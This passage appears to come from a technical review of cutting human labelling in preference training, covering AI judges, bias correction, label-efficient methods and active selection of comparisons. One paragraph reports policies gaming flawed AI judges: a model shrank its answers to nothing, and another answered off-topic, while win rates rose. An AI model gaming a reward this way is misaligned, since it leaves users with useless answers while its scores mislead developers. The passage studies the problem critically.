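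Huang and colleagues tested eight models on two domains, US public opinion (385 questions) and school mathematics (412 questions, where the model plays pupils who may get the answer wrong). How much a model's answers were worth varied substantially across models and domains. A model's result on opinion polls is therefore a poor guide to how well it would stand in for doctors, and a hospital would need its own set of old questions with doctors' answers.

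Simulated people can also get the direction of an effect right but its size wrong. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) compared models with 522 people who rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10. People rated headlines that favoured their own side 0.50 points higher than those that favoured the other side. The gap was 0.43 for GPT-5.2, 0.18 for Gemma 2 and about zero for the small Llama 3.2. Showing a credibility label raised people's ratings slightly and shifted the ratings of all three models too. But the label explained 0.3% of the variation in people's ratings, 0.2% in GPT-5.2's and 17% in Llama's. Such errors matter less to a team that only needs to know which of two answers people prefer than to one that needs to know how strongly they prefer it.

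### Correcting the average with a few human labels

If doctors label some of the pairs, the hospital can measure the judge's bias and subtract it. Suppose the judge picks the new version in 70% of 10,000 pairs. Doctors label another 200 pairs and choose the new version in 61% of them, while the judge chooses it in 72%. The judge's rate on these pairs is 11 points too high, so the corrected estimate is 70 − 11 = 59%.

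Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. The corrected estimate has no systematic error, however biased the judge is, provided that the labelled pairs are a random sample. But the measured bias is itself noisy, and with a poor judge the correction can add more noise than it removes. The remedy is to apply only part of it:

$$\hat\theta = \bar{s}_n + \lambda\,(\bar{a}_N - \bar{a}_n)$$

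Here $\bar{s}_n$ is the doctors' average on the $n$ labelled pairs, $\bar{a}_n$ is the judge's average on the same pairs, and $\bar{a}_N$ is the judge's average on the $N$ others. Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives the 59% above, and setting $\lambda = 0$ ignores the judge. The gain comes from adjusting for chance differences between the labelled pairs and the others. The judge rated the new version more favourably on the labelled pairs, which suggests that the doctors happened to get pairs that made it look better than it is.

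Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, give the best weight as $\lambda^* = \mathrm{Cov}(s,a)/\big((1+n/N)\,\mathrm{Var}(a)\big)$, where $s$ and $a$ are the human and AI labels for one pair. Substituting it into the variance gives the number of human labels that would be equally precise on their own:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 - \rho^2/(1 + n/N)} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{n}{1-\rho^2} \quad \text{as } N \to \infty$$

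The number $\rho$ is the correlation between the AI and human labels. The paper also proves that no other unbiased estimate from the same yes-or-no labels is more precise. The table shows what 200 human labels are worth. Its second column converts the correlation into an agreement rate, assuming that people and the AI each pick each side half the time.

| Correlation $\rho$ | Agreement | With 1,000 AI labels | With 10,000 | With unlimited AI labels |
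|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 253 | 265 | 267 |
| 0.7 | 85% | 338 | 385 | 392 |
| 0.9 | 95% | 615 | 971 | 1,053 |

Correlations of 0.9 are rare for preferences, because people disagree. Even a perfect judge of summaries would match only about 84% of raters' choices, as estimated earlier. Its correlation with the labels would be 0.68, so 200 human labels combined with its judgments would be worth at most 370 human labels alone.

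An AI judge can also agree with people often even when its verdicts don't correlate with theirs. If people find 90% of an assistant's answers acceptable, a judge that approves every answer agrees with them 90% of the time, but its verdicts don't distinguish acceptable answers from unacceptable ones.

A different correction estimates the judge's error rates. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) use a small human-labelled set to measure how often a judge flags bad answers and how often it flags good ones. If it flags 90% of bad answers, 10% of good ones and 26% of all answers, the true failure rate is (0.26 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10), or 20%. But with 80 good answers in the human-labelled set, the 10% estimate has a standard error of 3.4 percentage points, and an error of that size changes the result to 16% or 23%. Feng and colleagues found that their test performed much better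 with known error rates than with estimated ones. It was also somewhat less powerful than versions of prediction-powered inference, but has the advantage of showing which kind of mistake the judge makes.

### The factor-of-two limit

AI judges save the fewest human labels when a new model may be better than any existing one, which is when teams most want an AI judge. Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, then $\rho^2$ is at most one half, so even unlimited AI judgments save at most half the human labels.

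Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 900 right. A judge that is also 90% accurate makes 100 mistakes. It helps most if it catches all 100 wrong answers and mistakenly flags 100 right ones. The 800 answers it passes are then certain to be right, but each flagged answer is as likely to be right as wrong. A yes-or-no quantity with probability $q$ has variance $q(1-q)$, so the total variance falls from 1,000 × 0.09 = 90 before judging to 200 × 0.25 = 50 afterwards. The judge therefore makes each human label worth 90/50, or 1.8, labels. If both were 99% accurate, the factor would be 1.98. When a judge makes at least as many mistakes as the model, those mistakes always limit the gain to about this much. A judge that makes only half as many mistakes as the model could give a factor of up to 4.

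On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the measured factor exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts raised the factor somewhat, but it stayed below two for models near the judge's level. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 replaced experts in comparing chatbot answers, the factor approached two in some cases but never reached it. The judges were the leading models of 2024, but the theorem holds for any judge, including poorly instructed crowd workers.

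Without correction, a weak judge can rank models in exactly the reverse order of their quality. Suppose several models correctly answer every question that the judge gets right, plus some that the judge gets wrong. Each of these additional correct answers contradicts the judge and counts as a mistake, so the best model gets the lowest score.

The limit assumes that judging a task is about as hard as doing it. Checking whether an answer mentions a drug interaction may be much easier than writing the answer, in which case larger savings are possible.

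### Removing bias without human labels

Some biases are well known, so it is tempting to remove them by calculation alone. A team whose judge likes long answers might add a length term to the Bradley-Terry model, fit it to the judge's verdicts and subtract the part due to length. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, show that the verdicts can't supply this number. Their model of a judge that sees answer $a$ first and $b$ second is

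$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma\big(\theta_a - \theta_b + c\,(x_a - x_b) + \kappa\big)$$

where $\theta$ is an answer's quality, $x$ is 1 for an elaborate answer and 0 for a terse one, $c$ is the bias towards elaboration and $\kappa$ the bias towards the answer shown first. Adding any number $\delta$ to the quality of every elaborate answer and subtracting it from $c$ leaves all the probabilities unchanged. If an elaborate answer beats a terse one 88% of the time, the gap of 2 could be all quality, all bias, or a quality gap of −1 with a bias of 3. In tests on 48 sets of verdicts, the data contained no information about $c$, and collecting 26 times as many comparisons added none. Position bias is different, because the same pair can appear in both orders.

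Software still returns a value for $c$, but that value comes from the prior. The usual prior amounts to assuming that length and quality are unrelated. When Xu, Zeng and colleagues constructed answers whose length and quality were unrelated, the correction helped five cheap judges find more of the five best answers out of 30. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share found rose from 50% to 82%. The correction did not help stronger judges that already found all five, and the share found by Claude Haiku 4.5, which slightly preferred shorter answers, fell from 93% to 87%.

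On SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries with human scores, longer summaries tended to be better, so the length correction removed real differences in quality from the scores. The share of top summaries found fell from 52% to 43%. On Nectar, which ranks seven answers per prompt, the share of top answers found fell from 58% to 52%. The correction began to do harm once the correlation between length and quality passed a threshold, which ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 depending on the setup.

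A few trusted labels can show whether to correct the AI's verdicts. The proposed test applies the correction only if the corrected verdicts agree with those labels at least as well as the raw verdicts do. With 10 or more labels, the test never applied a harmful correction in 6,000 trials, but the trials reused 60 sets of answers, so the true failure rate could still be as high as 6%. The test also missed many helpful corrections, applying only 34% of them with 10 labels and 59% with 40.

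The other solution is to write a terse and an elaborate version of the same content and have the judge compare them. Both versions have the same $\theta$, which cancels, so the verdicts measure $c$ directly. This works only if the elaboration adds nothing that people value. In the experiment, the elaboration consisted of empty, authoritative-sounding clauses, but an elaborate medical answer may contain an explanation that doctors want.

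### From evaluation to training

The factor-of-two theorem is about estimating one average, such as a model's score, whereas training a reward model means estimating thousands of weights. Comparisons don't meet the theorem's condition either. If the order of the answers is random, people choose the first one half the time, and any judge better than chance is right more often than that. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that AI judgments can at most double the value of human labels in training.

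Pure bias correction may, however, help training even less. In evaluation, the AI judgments helped by showing whether the labelled pairs were typical. A reward model doesn't need this help because it takes the prompts and answers as input and can account for the differences itself. Suppose 70% of doctors choose the thorough answer to a certain kind of question. The remaining uncertainty about that 70% comes from which doctors happened to vote, and an AI judge given only the text can't predict which doctor will disagree.

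The same result follows from the gradient of the loss. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, a comparison with feature difference $z$ contributes $(p - c)z$ to the gradient, where $p$ is now the predicted probability and $c$ is the human label, 0 or 1. At the true weights, $p - c$ averages zero for any given text, so it is uncorrelated with anything computed from the text, including an AI verdict. The relevant $\rho$ is therefore zero, and AI verdicts do not raise the effective number of human labels above $n$.

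This holds for a reward model that can represent people's preferences exactly and has plenty of labels. Real projects have neither, so correction can still help. But by this argument, large savings in training seem to come from trusting the AI judgments to some degree. The judgments then act as a prior, and when they are wrong they can do the same kind of harm as any other wrong prior.

Two studies have built the correction into preference training. *DeDPO* (2026) applies it to image generators, using many cheap synthetic labels. It reports results that match or exceed those from fully human-labelled data and are clearly better than those from uncorrected synthetic labels. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) also reports that correction improved language models. In at least one of its experiments, though, the "human" labels came from a small model, Qwen3-1.7B,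 which also judged the results. That experiment shows that the method can recover one model's preferences from another's, which may be easier than recovering people's.

### Sending people the doubtful pairs

If an AI judge is right about most pairs, human labels are worth most on the pairs it gets wrong. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, try to find those pairs automatically. GPT-4o first labels the whole dataset, and a reward model trains on its labels. For each pair, the method then computes the gap

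$$\Delta = r(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})$$

where GPT-4o decided which answer counts as chosen. A large positive gap means that the pair fits the general pattern of GPT-4o's choices. A gap near or below zero means that it doesn't, often because GPT-4o made a mistake.

The method accepts labels with large positive gaps and reverses those with strongly negative gaps, without human review. People start labelling at the pairs whose gaps are just above those of the reversed pairs. A new reward model then trains on the human labels, which count several times, and the AI labels that seem reliable. After five rounds on a quarter of the data, the final reward model relabels the whole dataset for DPO.

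People labelled 6% of the pairs in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons and 7% of the pairs in the Reddit summary set. The table shows how often the resulting models beat the model before preference training, as judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Labels used for DPO | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
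| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels on every pair | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Labelling doubtful pairs clearly helped more than labelling the same number of random pairs. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues suggest that RLTHF beat full human labelling because it filtered out noisy labels. When they ran the rounds without human input, the reward model's accuracy stayed at about 75%, roughly where GPT-4o had started. The same happened when they included human labels but neither gave them extra weight nor removed the doubtful AI labels.

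The accuracy figures are weaker evidence about ordinary raters. The reward models matched 89.6% of the reference labels for helpfulness and harmlessness and 88.0% for summaries. Given the rates of agreement between raters reported earlier, even a perfect reward model should match only about 76% and 84% of ordinary raters' labels. The reference labels were therefore probably more consistent than ordinary raters' choices, and noisier labels might reduce the savings.

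The method also tends to miss systematic mistakes. If GPT-4o always favours longer answers, the reward model learns to do so too. Pairs decided by this bias then get large positive gaps, so they look safe and no doctor reviews them. RLTHF does have people review a sample of the safest-looking pairs, but the sample is less than 0.1% of the data, which is at most ten pairs in a dataset of 10,000. If one safe-looking label in ten were wrong, a sample of ten would contain no errors about 35% of the time. A hospital could make the check more reliable by having doctors review 100 such pairs, at a cost of about $2,100.

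### Stretching a small set of labels

Other methods stop collecting human labels after the first few hundred or thousand and use a model to extend those labels to more data. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*, start from the fact that many organisations have plenty of single answers that nobody has compared with other answers. They put the cost of an expert comparison at $10 to $30, consistent with the earlier estimate for doctors.

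SSPO scores each answer by the average log-probability that the policy gives its tokens. From the labelled pairs, it finds the threshold that best separates chosen answers from rejected ones. It then treats unlabelled answers above the threshold as good and those below as bad, and trains on them along with the labelled pairs. Early in training, nearly all the weight is on the labelled pairs, and it shifts towards the unlabelled answers as the scores become more reliable.

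SSPO raised Mistral-7B's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval to 26.7% using 611 labelled pairs (1% of the UltraFeedback collection) and 20,786 unlabelled answers. The best alternative method reached 18.2% with the same labels and 19.1% with ten times as many. On Llama-3-8B, SSPO scored about the same as the best alternative with 1% of the labels (14.8% against 14.9%) but higher with 10% (20.7% against 16.7%).

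These numbers don't show how well 611 human choices would work, because UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo judged the results. Some of the gain may also come from the unlabelled answers themselves, which were mostly well written. Lee and colleagues give the example of a user who wants to sew on a button. Another method's model replied in two vague sentences, while SSPO's gave numbered steps, much like an unlabelled answer in its training data. An artificial test with words also suggests that the unlabelled data helped. When half of the labels were reversed, so that they carried no information on average, SSPO still scored 76% with ten labelled pairs. That accuracy must have come from luck or from the unlabelled data.

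*GFRIEND* (Zhao, Bai and Zhao, 2025) expands each comparison into several written judgments. A language model judges the same pair many times and gives its reasons, without knowing which answer people chose. Judgments that match the human label count as right, and the rest count as wrong. Each right judgment is then paired with each wrong one, so two right and three wrong judgments make six training pairs, with more weight on those where the model was confident. Using 3,000 comparisons from a collection of 80,000, the paper reports reward models on a par with those trained on large datasets. The human label still contributes at most one bit to all six pairs, and whatever else the reward model learns comes from the language model's reasoning. A judgment that reaches the right verdict for a bad reason also still counts as right.

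LENS, the method in *Limited Preference Data?* (Tao, Du and Li, 2025), creates synthetic comparisons without writing any text. It turns each answer into an embedding, compresses it to 16 numbers with a small network, adds a little random noise and expands the result into a new embedding. It then labels variants of the chosen answer as better than variants of the rejected one. A pair keeps its order if the original reward gap is larger than the errors from the noise and the compression, so near-ties are the most likely to end up with the wrong label.

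Starting from 1,000 pairs, each reward model picked the best of 16 answers to new prompts, and a separate, much stronger reward model scored the picks.

| Training data for the reward model | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 original pairs | 1.43 | 0.78 |
| Expanded 8 times with AI-written answers (best version) | 1.93 | 1.23 |
| Expanded 8 times with LENS | 2.20 | 1.48 |
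| Expanded 8 times with embeddings from a simple bell curve | 0.94 | 0.43 |

LENS generated its data in 0.2 hours, while the text method took 3.6 hours. With only 100 original pairs, using LENS to expand the data fourfold raised the score from 0.68 to 0.93.

No person judged these results. The synthetic pairs encode a prior assumption, that similar answers deserve similar rewards, and add no new information about what people want. The method depends heavily on measuring similarity well. In the last row of the table, the cruder way of generating embeddings did worse than adding no synthetic pairs. The assumption also fails where a small change matters a lot. Two answers that differ only in whether the dose is 5 or 50 milligrams may have nearly the same embedding, and Tao and colleagues' method would then give their variants nearly the same reward.

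## Choosing which comparisons to ask for

RLTHF reduced the number of human labels needed by sending people the pairs that an AI judge had probably got wrong. If the reward model also outputs an uncertainty estimate, a developer can choose pairs more precisely by estimating how much the model would learn from a label before paying for it. Choosing comparisons this way is called active selection.

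A single score per answer isn't enough for this. Suppose a hospital trains 100 reward models on the same labels, each from a different random start. Their predictions agree where the labels determine which answer is better and differ elsewhere. The table shows four pairs of answers. For simplicity, half the models make one prediction for each pair and half make another. The last column shows how much information about which half is right we can expect from one doctor's choice between the answers.

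| Pair | Half the models predict | The other half predict | Variance | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known tie | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 bits |
| Known winner | 95% | 95% | 0 | 0 bits |
| Mild dispute | 70% | 30% | 0.04 | 0.12 bits |
| Sharp dispute | 90% | 10% | 0.16 | 0.53 bits |

The average prediction is 50% for the known tie and for both disputes, so a developer who saw only the average couldn't tell the tie from the disputes. A label on the known tie is wasted because every model already predicts that doctors will split evenly.

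### How much exploration a prior saves

Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, is a simple way to act on this kind of uncertainty. The learner draws one version of the rewards at random from those it still considers plausible, then picks the option that would be best if that version were true. If a hospital's model gives the short answer a 70% chance of being the best, Thompson sampling tries it 70% of the time. The method keeps trying options that might be good and rarely tries those that are probably bad.

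Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, proved a bound on its regret. Let $A^*$ be the best option, $\Delta_t$ the expected loss in round $t$ from not choosing it, and $I_t$ the information that the round is expected to provide about which option is best. They call $\Gamma_t = \Delta_t^2 / I_t$ the information ratio. If it never exceeds $\bar\Gamma$, the expected regret over $T$ rounds satisfies

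$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Delta_t = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sqrt{\Gamma_t I_t} \;\le\; \sqrt{\bar\Gamma\, T \sum_{t=1}^{T} I_t} \;\le\; \sqrt{\bar\Gamma\, H(A^*)\, T}$$

The middle step uses the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. The last step holds because the information gained about the best option can't exceed the initial uncertainty about it. This uncertainty is the entropy of the prior, $H(A^*) = -\sum_a p(a) \ln p(a)$, where $p(a)$ is the prior probability that option $a$ is best.

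Suppose the hospital is choosing among 16 templates for discharge letters, and in each round a doctor marks one letter as acceptable or not. Without prior knowledge, every template is equally likely to be the best, and the entropy is $\ln 16$, or 2.77. If a specialist gives one template a 90% chance and spreads the rest evenly, the entropy is 0.60. Russo and Van Roy show that $\bar\Gamma$ is at most half the number of options, which is 8 here. The average loss per round is therefore guaranteed to be below 0.1 after about 2,200 rounds without the specialist and about 480 with one. The number of rounds needed to guarantee a given average loss is proportional to the entropy, so it falls toward zero as the specialist approaches certainty.

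The result averages over truths drawn from the prior itself, so it offers no protection when the specialist is confidently wrong.

It also needs some adapting for preference fine-tuning. The limit of 8 assumes that the learner sees the reward of each answer it tries, but a comparison shows only which of two answers won, so the information ratio needs a different limit. Regret also depends on the quality of every answer shown to a doctor, while the developer mostly cares about the final policy. This second difference is minor, because the expected loss of a policy picked at random from the whole run equals the run's average loss.

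The number of possible answers is a bigger problem. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling for Logistic Bandits* (2024) points out that the entropy of the best option can grow without limit as the number of options increases. It replaces this entropy with that of a rounded version of the unknown parameters, so nearly equivalent options no longer count separately. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Thompson Sampling with Many Actions* (2018) also extends the analysis to very large sets of options. If the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ features, $\bar\Gamma$ is at most $d/2$ however many options there are, because trying one option also gives information about similar options.

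### Questions that are worth asking

Thompson sampling only tries options that could be the best, but testing an option that can't be the best is sometimes more informative. *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2014) gives an example in which exactly one of many features matters and every test result is error-free. With 4,096 features, as in the earlier example, Thompson sampling tests them one at a time and may need thousands of tests. A learner that instead tests a mixture of half the remaining features can rule out half of them by checking whether the mixture gives any reward, so it finds the right feature in 12 tests. Real labels provide 0.36 bits each, so getting the 12 bits needed to identify the feature would take at least 34 comparisons.

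Their alternative, information-directed sampling, chooses options to minimise the information ratio, which is the squared expected loss per unit of information gained about the best option. In this example, it carries out that halving search.

Comparisons should be chosen for what they reveal about the best option, because identifying the best of ten answers takes only 3.3 bits, while ranking all ten takes about 21.8. A learner that tries to learn all of people's preferences will therefore use most of its labels to order answers it should never give. Russo and Van Roy illustrate this with a shop that could display all its products but keeps hiding the customer's favourites to learn which products the customer likes next best.

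The same mistake shows up in an experiment with language models. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of choosing two answers to label from the 100 that a small Gemini model wrote for each prompt. The "infomax" rule chose the pair with the highest variance in predicted choices across an ensemble of ten reward models. "Double Thompson sampling" drew two members of the ensemble and took the answer each scored highest. Infomax did very well early on but later fell far behind. The researchers suspect this is because it collected information whether or not that information helped to find good answers.

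Double Thompson sampling did best, needing only about 3,000 labels to match what random pairs achieved with 30,000. The language model stayed fixed and the final system gave the highest-scoring of 100 answers, so the reduction in labels came from the choice of pairs. The best rule without uncertainty estimates, which favoured answers with high predicted rewards, also beat random pairs but did much worse than double Thompson sampling.

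Another reward model simulated the raters. It gave the same label twice about 62% of the time, close to the 63% agreement reported for the Anthropic helpfulness data, so the labels were at least realistically noisy.

### Ten times fewer simulated labels

Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind later trained the language model as well. Their policy is a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, and each round of training has four steps.

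1. The current policy writes 16 answers to each of 64 new prompts.
2. For each prompt, an ensemble of 100 reward models predicts the choice for every pair, and the method selects the pair with the highest variance.
3. A simulated rater chooses the better answer in each of the 64 selected pairs.
4. The reward model learns from the 64 choices, and then the policy learns from the reward model.

Training 100 full reward models would take far too much computation, so the ensemble members share one language model. Each member adds the outputs of two small networks to a common estimate of the reward, one random and fixed, the other trained on the labels. The trained network can learn to cancel the random one where there are labels, but elsewhere the random part remains and the members disagree. The random networks therefore act as a prior that includes its own uncertainty. The ensemble adds less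 than 5% to the number of parameters.

In one example, the model has to classify a comment about water in food as positive or negative. Among its 16 answers, the pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral.", which gives a rater a real choice. The pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing.

The policy's update also contains a small change that made long runs possible. For an answer $y$ paired with $y'$, training raises or lowers the probability of $y$ in proportion to

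$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon$$

where $P$ is the reward model's prediction and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number, which they call an "affirmative nudge". If the reward model gives $y$ a 60% chance of winning, the signals without the nudge are +0.10 for $y$ and −0.10 for $y'$. With $\epsilon = 0.02$, say, they become +0.12 and −0.08. Without the nudge, performance collapsed after a while, and the usual remedies of stopping early or learning more slowly gave worse results. The nudge may work for the same reason as MaPPO, which also weakens the push against rejected answers so that training doesn't make both answers unlikely.

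The tenfold reduction in labels described earlier, from 200,000 for offline training (on the initial model's answers only) to fewer than 20,000, combines the effects of fresh answers and well-chosen pairs. Asghari and colleagues also trained an online version that picks two of the 16 answers at random for labeling. In their plots, this version does much better than offline training, and the full method does better still. But they don't quantify either improvement, so we can't tell how much of the reduction comes from online updating and how much from using uncertainty to choose pairs.

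Even a number for the first step would combine the effects of several changes. The online version also has the nudge, and it trains the policy on the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 answers, while the offline version trains on random pairs. The second step mixes fewer changes. The full method's reward model has a larger final network, but giving the other methods a similar one didn't help them.

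The paper's most striking claim is that a million labels collected this way would match a billion collected offline. This 1,000-fold saving is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted each method's win rate against the initial model with the curve

$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

where $n$ is the number of labels and $a$ and $b$ are fitted separately for each method. Setting two such curves equal shows that the number of offline labels needed grows as a power of the number of online labels. To get from 200,000 offline labels at 20,000 online ones to a billion at a million, that power has to be about 2.2. Small errors in the fitted exponents therefore become large errors in the forecast. The experiments used 200,000 training prompts, so a billion labels is 5,000 times beyond the data. The curve also assumes that both methods would eventually win every comparison.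 If offline training levels off at a lower win rate, no number of offline labels would be enough, and the ratio would lose its meaning.

The simulated rater was a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, and it also judged the final results. Real raters have biases and disagreements that this model doesn't represent. Training would also have to wait for them in each of the roughly 312 rounds needed to collect 20,000 labels in batches of 64. If each batch took a day, the run would last over ten months.

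### Random pairs as a rival

In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues reached a much less encouraging result. They trained four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters using online DPO, with AI judges in place of people. In each setting, they compared random pairs with an active method that first keeps the prompts for which the policy's answers are least predictable, then picks the pairs with the largest gap in implied reward, $|h_\theta(x,y_1) - h_\theta(x,y_2)|$.

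They report results for 27 combinations of task, model and judge, with three training runs for each. Random pairs had the higher average win rate in 17 combinations and the active method in the other 10, but many of the differences in both directions were within the variation between runs. With GPT-5 judging responses to general instructions, Qwen2.5-7B beat its starting version 54.7% of the time after training on random pairs and 49.0% after training on selected ones, so training on the selected pairs did not improve it.

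The active method also took about 20 times as long per cycle, 181 seconds compared with 9. The extra time matters a lot when an AI judge supplies labels within seconds, but it would matter little in a hospital where a doctor spends five minutes on each label, provided the method reduced the number of labels needed.

Selection did prevent some collapses. On the harmlessness task with the safety-trained judge Beaver, random pairs lowered Gemma-2B's average score on seven standard benchmarks by 9.6 points. The spread between runs was so large that the average probably reflects a single collapsed run. With selected pairs, the score stayed the same. But selection didn't protect models reliably. On general instructions with a small DeBERTa reward model as the judge, Llama-3.2-3B lost 9.4 points with selected pairs and gained 1.1 with random ones. With Skywork as the judge, two of the three models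 had severe average losses under both methods.

Win rates from the DeBERTa judge can also be misleading. Qwen3-1.7B trained on random pairs won 98% of this judge's harmlessness comparisons, but its benchmark score fell by 5.3 points. A Llama model trained with the same judge answered "What does naphthalene do?" with a remark about a presidential election. When Beaver was the judge, Gemma-2B's answers shrank from about 206 characters to none, while its win rate rose above 70%. The judge rewarded empty answers because they can't be harmful. Choosing better pairs can't fix judges like these, because they mislabel those pairs too.

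### How both results can hold

The two 2026 studies seem to disagree about active selection, but they tested different things.

| | Asghari and colleagues | Oh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline for the main result | Labels on the initial model's answers | Random pairs of the current model's answers |
| Prompts | All | Those with the least predictable answers |
| Pairs | Those on which the ensemble disagrees most | Those with the largest gap in implied reward |
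| Reward model | Separate, with uncertainty estimates | None, since DPO trains the policy directly |
| Policy | 9 billion parameters | 1.7 to 7 billion parameters |

The results differ partly because the baselines differ. Oh and colleagues use fresh answers in their random-selection baseline too, while Asghari and colleagues count the benefit of fresh answers as part of their saving. The closest comparison to Oh and colleagues' result is the difference between Asghari and colleagues' two online versions, which has no published number.

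The selection rules are also nearly opposite. A gap of 3 in implied reward means that the policy already gives one answer a 95% chance of winning, so the pair resembles the known winner in the first table. Labeling it produces a large correction if the policy is wrong, but usually only confirms the ranking. At the start of training, the gaps contain no information because the policy is identical to the reference model and every implied reward is zero. Choosing prompts for their unpredictable answers has a related weakness, because a request for a poem produces unpredictable answers even if the model can predict accurately which poems people like.

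The separate reward model probably matters too. Once it has learned from a label, it can score many unlabelled answers, so an informative label also improves training on those answers. Asghari and colleagues tried updating the policy without a reward model but couldn't get competitive results.

Oh and colleagues suggest another explanation, that pretraining already gives models so much knowledge that training on random samples of their answers is enough. This may be true of the tasks they tested, but it can't be the full explanation, because Asghari and colleagues also started from a pretrained and fine-tuned model that was only slightly larger. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one active method. Their study is good evidence against that method and a good reason to require a random online baseline in other studies. A convincing test would run the ensemble and random selection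 in the same online loop and report how many human labels each needs.

### Smaller budgets

Cercola and colleagues tested active selection at a scale of 1,400 labels, which a hospital is more likely to have than 20,000. Their method uses the uncertainty in the final layer of a reward model. It takes the best answer according to a Thompson sample, then chooses another to compare it with. A setting $\alpha$ determines whether the second answer is another strong one ($\alpha = 1$), the one whose result against the first is most uncertain ($\alpha = 0$), or a compromise.

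| Labels | Random pairs | $\alpha = 0$ | $\alpha = 0.5$ | $\alpha = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 (average of three runs) | 56.1% | 59.6% | 59.7% | 59.3% |
| 3,500 (one run) | 54.9% | 58.7% | 61.6% | 63.5% |

The percentages show how often the reward model predicted the preferred answer to new prompts. Active selection helped at every setting. With 1,400 labels, the choice of rival answer made almost no difference, but with 3,500 it was better to compare strong answers with each other. Dwaracherla and colleagues saw the same pattern when infomax fell behind double Thompson sampling. Presumably, information about weak answers loses its value once the learner can recognise them.

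If so, it is a little surprising that Asghari and colleagues succeeded with a rule much like infomax. Perhaps their policy had stopped producing weak answers as it improved, so few of the disputed pairs were irrelevant.

The evidence at 3,500 labels is weak. Random pairs did worse there than at 1,400 labels, which suggests that chance shifts these results by at least a point or two. The reward model had only 70 million parameters, and another model supplied the labels. Cercola and colleagues didn't measure whether any policy improved. They also cite Christiano and colleagues' earlier work on robots and Atari games, where choosing the clips on which an ensemble disagreed most worsened results on some tasks.

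### Answers the model hardly ever gives

All these methods can only choose among answers that the policy has already written. If the policy has a 0.1% chance of writing the best answer each time it is sampled, a set of 16 samples will include that answer only 1.6% of the time.

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) prove in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* how badly this can go for online DPO. Their example has two possible answers, and the reference model almost never gives the better one. With some fixed probability, every policy that online DPO produces in the first $\frac{1}{2}e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds is at least 1/8 worse than the best policy. At $\beta = 0.01$, that is about 134,000 rounds.

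Their method, XPO, compares an answer $y$ from the current policy with an answer $\tilde y$ from the reference model, or from another fixed source, and adds one term to the DPO loss:

$$\alpha \sum_{i=1}^{t} \log \pi(\tilde y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here $\alpha$ is a small positive weight. Training minimises the loss, so the term lowers the probability of the answers the reference model usually gives and raises that of others. The policy thus behaves as if untested answers were better than the evidence shows, a principle theorists call optimism. If one of those answers really is better, the policy has found it, and if not, the next labels correct the mistake.

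Xie and colleagues prove that after $T$ rounds the best policy so far falls short of the optimum by at most about

$$e^{2R_{\max}} \sqrt{\frac{C \log|\Pi|}{T}}$$

apart from some smaller factors. $R_{\max}$ is the range of the rewards and $|\Pi|$ the number of policies that the model could represent. $C$ measures how well a single distribution could cover the answers of all these policies. Unlike the earlier measures of coverage, it refers to the best possible distribution instead of the reference model. In the example with two answers it is at most 2, however rarely the reference model gives the better one, so the exponential dependence on $1/\beta$ disappears.

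The proof assumes that people's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, that one of the candidate policies is optimal, and that the computer finds the policy with the lowest loss. Finding that policy probably gets harder as $\beta$ shrinks, which is when the guarantee would be most valuable.

The factor $e^{2R_{\max}}$ is another weakness. With a reward range of 4, it multiplies the bound by about 3,000, and the number of labels needed by the square of that. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to weak opponents. Suppose the reference model's answer has a reward of 0 and two better answers have rewards of 4 and 5. They win 98.2% and 99.3% of the time against the reference model's answer, so telling them apart takes many labels. The better one wins 73% of the time when the two are compared directly.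 The paper's method therefore periodically replaces the opponent with the latest trained policy, and the number of labels it needs grows only polynomially with the reward range.

Experimental support for XPO is still limited. After three rounds of training on Llama-3-8B, with a preference model rating the responses, XPO had a length-corrected win rate of 29.4% on AlpacaEval 2.0, against 27.3% for the same procedure without the extra term. On Arena-Hard, the win rates were 27.2% and 24.9%. Xie and colleagues warn that changing the random seed can shift these win rates by three or four points, which is more than either gain.

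## What happens when the prior is wrong

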